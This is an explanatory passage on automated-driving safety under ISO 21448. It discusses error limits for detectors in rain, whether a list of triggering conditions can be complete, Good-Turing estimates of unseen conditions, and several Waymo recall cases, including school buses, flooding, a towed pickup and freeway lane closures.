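A claim that a detector handles rain is hard to assess unless it states which error the developers measured, what limit they set on it, what share of real objects the detector still reports, and how many independent recordings they used. Neither a good average over all weather nor an unchanged AUROC supports the claim. Patel and Jung could not have established such a claim with the nuScenes rain scenes at any of their limits, however well the detector had performed.

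If the outcome is "not determined", they advise treating the condition as unverified and recording more data. If it is "not applicable", the developers can select a separate threshold for rain. The car then needs a rain signal, and that signal's mistakes count toward the permitted error. The developers can also restrict the ODD or choose one stricter threshold that passes in every condition but rejects more cars.

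If a detector passes in every condition, the team also doesn't need to know how often it rains. A detector that meets its error limit in both clear weather and rain meets it for any mixture of the two, because the average error rate can't exceed the higher of the two rates. This holds only if the rain on the road resembles the rain in the recordings, and recordings of a few showers in one city would be weak evidence.

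The study does not establish that rain caused the additional errors. Patel and Jung classified a scene as rain if its description contained the word "rain", which doesn't distinguish a downpour from drizzle or falling rain from a wet road. Some "clear" scenes may also have wet roads. Rain and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic. For instance, if the rain scenes contained more parked vans, the detector could have made the additional errors by mistaking vans for cars.

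For this reason, Patel and Jung call rain only a potential triggering condition, and they did not connect the errors to any vehicle behaviour. A stronger test would record the same streets wet and dry, with similar traffic and a measured rainfall rate. If the error share rose with the rainfall, the evidence that rain triggers the errors would be much stronger. The team would still have to find out whether the wrong detections last long enough to make a car brake or swerve.

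## Whether the list can be complete

A team could have enough recordings to test its detector in every condition on its list and still know nothing about the conditions that nobody thought of or recorded. Before release, the developer would like to argue that this gap doesn't matter. The argument has four premises:

1. The team has covered every source of triggering conditions, such as weather, road layout and other road users.
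2. The team has covered the combinations of conditions that matter.
3. The vehicle handles every condition on the list.
4. Whatever remains unknown is rare enough to accept.

If all four premises are true, the remaining risk is acceptable. The fourth has to make up for any shortfall in the first two, because a condition the team overlooked becomes part of the unknown remainder.

### Sources in an open world

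A developer can support the first premise with a scheme that has a category for everything. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe scenarios with a six-layer model: the road network and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving and movable objects, environmental conditions, and digital information such as the state of a traffic light. It is hard to think of anything outside the car that doesn't fit into one of these layers.

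However, new things keep appearing in each layer. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* points out that new phenomena may emerge even if the first set of conditions was sufficient. For example, an analyst listing conditions in 2010 would probably not have included rental scooters lying across the pavement.

A scooter still belongs in the fourth layer, so the scheme was complete even though its entries were not. But a tester can't work out what to put on the track from a heading as broad as "objects", and once the team replaces the heading with specific entries, it can leave something out again. The layers also describe the world, not the network, so an analyst can't use them to identify which ordinary sights a particular network handles badly.

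### Combinations that interact

The number of combinations grows too quickly for anyone to test them all, so the second premise covers only those that matter. To select them, the team has to predict which conditions make each other worse.

In an invented example, a car needs to detect pedestrians 40 metres away. On a clear day its detector finds them at 70 metres. Rain shortens this range by 10 metres and dusk by 15. If the two effects add up, the range in rain at dusk is 45 metres, and the team can skip the combined test. But at dusk, a wet road also reflects the headlights of oncoming cars. If the reflections shorten the range by another 10 metres, it falls to 35 metres and the car detects the pedestrian too late.

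The best way to defend the premise is to test a sample of combinations and check whether the effects add up as expected. If they do in 200 randomly chosen pairs, strong interactions between two conditions are probably uncommon. The sample can't rule out a few pairs that interact strongly, and it provides little evidence about interactions among four or five conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, BMW's account of its level 3 system, accepts that however much engineers improve pedestrian detection, they can never be certain that it will meet its requirement under every new combination of environmental factors.

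### Known conditions that return

The third premise concerns only conditions the team knows about, but the amount of evidence it needs is still a problem. If each condition needs at least 299 independent recordings to support a 1% error limit, the road sweeper's 87 conditions need about 26,000 recordings. The results apply to one version of the software, and retraining can change how the next version behaves in any of the 87 conditions.

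Updates to ordinary decision software can have the same effect. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a car yielded to a school bus, the software could classify the car as being in the way and make it drive on. These features existed before the problem appeared. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November, which suggests that an update brought out the behaviour.

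Any American list of triggering conditions would include a stopped school bus, and Waymo issued a remedy for how its vehicles behave around one. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

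A developer can defend the third premise by running every new version on recordings of all the old conditions before release. This catches many relapses if the recordings are varied enough. Ten recordings of school buses from one suburb would not be.

### What the standard asks for

Listing more conditions can't establish that the list is complete, because new conditions can arise, known ones can interact, and an update to the system can require the team to reassess conditions it had already resolved.

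ISO 21448 does not require a complete list. Clause 11 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The fourth premise of the completeness argument comes closest to this requirement.

A team can measure the risk from conditions it has not identified by counting dangerous outcomes on ordinary drives. The car meets these conditions as often as they occur, and the team can count the outcomes without knowing their causes. This can be practical for driver assistance. In an example from BMW's framework, a lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. About 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence.

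A level 3 system can't rely on the driver in this way, so its permitted failure rate is far lower. Proving that a finished system meets this rate by road testing alone would take a large fleet and many years, a problem BMW's framework calls the "approval trap". BMW instead tests redundant components separately and calculates the whole system's risk from the results, but the calculated risk would be too low if an unknown condition could disable two sensors together.

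### Estimating what nobody has seen

A team can learn something about the conditions it has missed from the ones it has found. If almost every failure has a cause that is not yet on the list, many causes must still be missing. If the same few causes keep recurring, the missing ones probably account for few failures.

The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. In an invented example, a test fleet records 400 dangerous detection failures, and engineers assign each one to a triggering condition:

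| Times the condition appeared | Conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 24 | 24 |
| Twice | 10 | 20 |
| Three times or more | 26 | 356 |
| Total | 60 | 400 |

If *n₁* is the number of conditions seen exactly once and *N* is the number of failures, the estimated probability that the next failure has a condition not yet on the list is:

*P(new) ≈ n₁ / N = 24 / 400 = 6%*

The engineers can see why by setting aside each failure in turn and treating it as the next one. For 24 of the 400 failures, none of the other 399 involves the same condition, so the engineers would have been seeing that condition for the first time. A common approximation for the standard error is √(*n₁* + 2*n₂* − *n₁*²/*N*) / *N*, where *n₂* is the number of conditions seen twice. Here it is 1.6 percentage points, giving a range of about 3% to 9%.

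The team can then convert the share into a rate. If the fleet drove 2 million kilometres, it had one dangerous failure every 5,000 kilometres, and one from an unseen condition about every 83,000. If the team's acceptance criterion allows one such failure every 500,000 kilometres, the team can conclude that the system is not ready for release without knowing which conditions are missing.

It doesn't provide the number of missing conditions, which matters when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a great many rare conditions together cause a substantial share of failures. The count in the table is compatible with two very different situations:

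| | Few unseen conditions | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen conditions | 30 | 6,000 |
| Share of failures from each | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Unseen share now | 6% | 6% |
| Unseen share after another 400 failures | 2.7% | 5.98% |

If 30 conditions remain unseen, further testing would soon find many of them. If 6,000 remain, the next 400 failures would reveal only about 24, and fixing all 24 would prevent about one failure in 4,000. The estimate of 6% is sound in both cases, but in the second it would fall very slowly with more testing. The developer would then do better to make the whole vehicle more tolerant of missed objects, for instance by adding a second type of sensor.

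The estimate also assumes that future failures come from the same mixture as past ones. It is no longer justified when the fleet moves to a city with snow or when developers retrain the network. The team can partly check for such changes by looking at the latest failures. About six failures with new triggering conditions among the last 100 would fit the estimate, while 20 would mean that something has probably changed.

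Failures that nobody notices are harder to deal with. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, there is no collision and she never appears in the object list. A condition that causes only such misses goes uncounted until one of them leads to a collision. A team can find these cases by comparing the camera's objects with those of another sensor or by having people review a random sample of drives. The sample needs to be random because reviewing only hard braking would again leave out the cases in which the car did nothing.

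The estimate also depends on how finely engineers describe the conditions. If they record "red umbrella in drizzle" and "black umbrella in drizzle" separately, more conditions appear only once and the estimate rises. If they record everything as "poor visibility", it drops to zero. They should therefore fix the level of detail before counting. They also have to count independent encounters, because ten cars that fail at the same roadworks provide only one example.

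### Returning a new condition to the analysis

No estimate made before release stays valid for the life of a fleet, so clause 13 of the standard requires monitoring in operation. A newly found condition can go back through the analysis as follows:

1. The manufacturer records the event and decides whether the fleet can keep operating in that condition.
2. Engineers reconstruct the event and identify the insufficiency behind it.
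3. They describe the condition broadly enough to include similar cases, and check which other hazardous behaviours it could cause.
4. They change the system or its operational design domain (ODD), and test the new version on both the new condition and the old ones.
5. Monitoring continues, partly to find out whether the remedy works.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. As a first step, Waymo narrowed the ODD that same day by restricting operation at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a final remedy. A list limited to what perception might miss would not have included this failure, because the car had detected the water.

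### Two collisions with one pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck through Phoenix, Arizona. The pickup faced backwards and hung at an angle to the tow truck, which was driving straight ahead in a shared centre turn lane. Part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

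Both collisions occurred at low relative speed, with no passengers in either car and no injuries. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes them to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the cars to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) specifies that the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle had a significant steering angle, so the vehicle stayed at an angle and did not follow in the tow truck's track. The pickup faced backwards, so its rearmost axle was the front axle, whose wheels steer. If those wheels stay turned, the pickup keeps rolling off to one side while the tow truck pulls it forwards.

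Waymo informed NHTSA on 15 December and began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. By 12 January 2024, every affected vehicle had it. The company discussed the case with NHTSA four more times, and on 7 February its Safety Board decided that the circumstances warranted a recall report. (The report gives the year as 2023, evidently by mistake.) The recall covered 444 vehicles. NHTSA also summarises the defect as inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement.

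The company's and the regulator's records are not independent, because manufacturers write these recall reports themselves. No separate investigation confirms Waymo's explanation.

### Perception or prediction

On the available evidence, the fault was in motion prediction. Both records cite the predicted motion, and neither mentions a missed or misclassified pickup. The car could have detected the pickup perfectly and still hit it. Suppose the pickup moves at 10 m/s with its body at 20 degrees to the lane. Software that predicts motion along a vehicle's long axis would predict a sideways shift of 3.4 metres in the next second, about the width of a lane. If the predicted shift were to the left, the software would predict a clear lane by the time the car arrived, but the pickup would not actually have moved sideways.

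This mechanism is only a plausible reconstruction. Waymo left the cause field of the recall report blank, and neither record describes the sensor data. Perception may have contributed, for example by estimating the pickup's angle badly or by failing to recognise that the two trucks were connected. If so, the prediction software was working from wrong information, and a better predictor alone might not have prevented the collisions.

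In ISO's terms, the triggering condition is a towed vehicle that projects into the car's lane and persistently moves in a different direction from the one it faces. The functional insufficiency is the software's inability to predict such motion, and the output insufficiency is the wrong predicted path. The hazardous behaviour is the car driving on into the pickup. Nobody was hurt, so there was no harm in the standard's sense.

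### Which method could have listed it

A cause tree is a good way to find this condition. The earlier tree for missing braking has a branch in which the software detects someone but predicts the wrong movement. An analyst who applies that branch to vehicles has to ask which vehicles do not move the way they point, and could think of a skidding car, a sliding trailer or a badly towed truck. An analyst using STPA can reach the same question from a loss scenario in which the controller gives no brake command because of a wrong prediction.

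Guide words could work as well if the team applied them to the inputs of the prediction software. "Other than", applied to a vehicle's direction of travel, describes the pickup almost exactly. But CV-HAZOP deals with computer vision, so its hazards are losses of visual information. The road sweeper's ontology includes vehicles that carry things, which comes close to towing, but its stages end with tracking. Either method might have led the team to list a towed pickup as hard to recognise, and so to test the wrong part of the software.

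A search of recorded drives could have found such a truck only if one had been recorded. Experts who examined LiDAR scenes in the Bosch study noticed cars loaded on a trailer, a related condition, but they were looking for missed objects. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver, and the company had reported one truck of this kind. One sighting in 10 million miles is compatible with a true frequency from one in 1.8 million to one in 400 million miles. Even if such trucks appear once in 10 million miles on average, a test drive of that length has a 37% chance of encountering none. The two collisions are a single sighting in a Good-Turing count because both cars hit the same truck.

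A search in simulation could have found the problem quickly, but only if someone had first added a towed vehicle with a variable angle to the scenario.

This condition is easier to derive after the collisions than before them. A cause tree detailed enough to contain it would also contain hundreds of other odd vehicles, and an analyst would have had little reason to test this one first. The records also don't describe how the new software works. It may handle any vehicle that moves at an angle to its own axis, or only vehicles under tow.

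### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are a much more obvious condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane.

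The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated all driverless vehicles by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded its remote staff's ability to assist.

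The report attributes the Bay Area entries to wrongly prioritising hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is an insufficiency in planning and the second is one in perception. The remedy addressed both.

It did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips throughout the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Rivers gives the number of recalled vehicles as 4,488.

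Monitoring worked in that the company found the incidents, restricted the fleet and reported them. The tests before the June release evidently did not represent the closures the cars met in the autumn. Roadworks belong to the third of the six layers and would appear on almost any list of potential triggering conditions, so a more complete list would not have prevented these incidents. The team needed a more detailed description of how crews close a lane, and stronger evidence that the cars could handle such closures.
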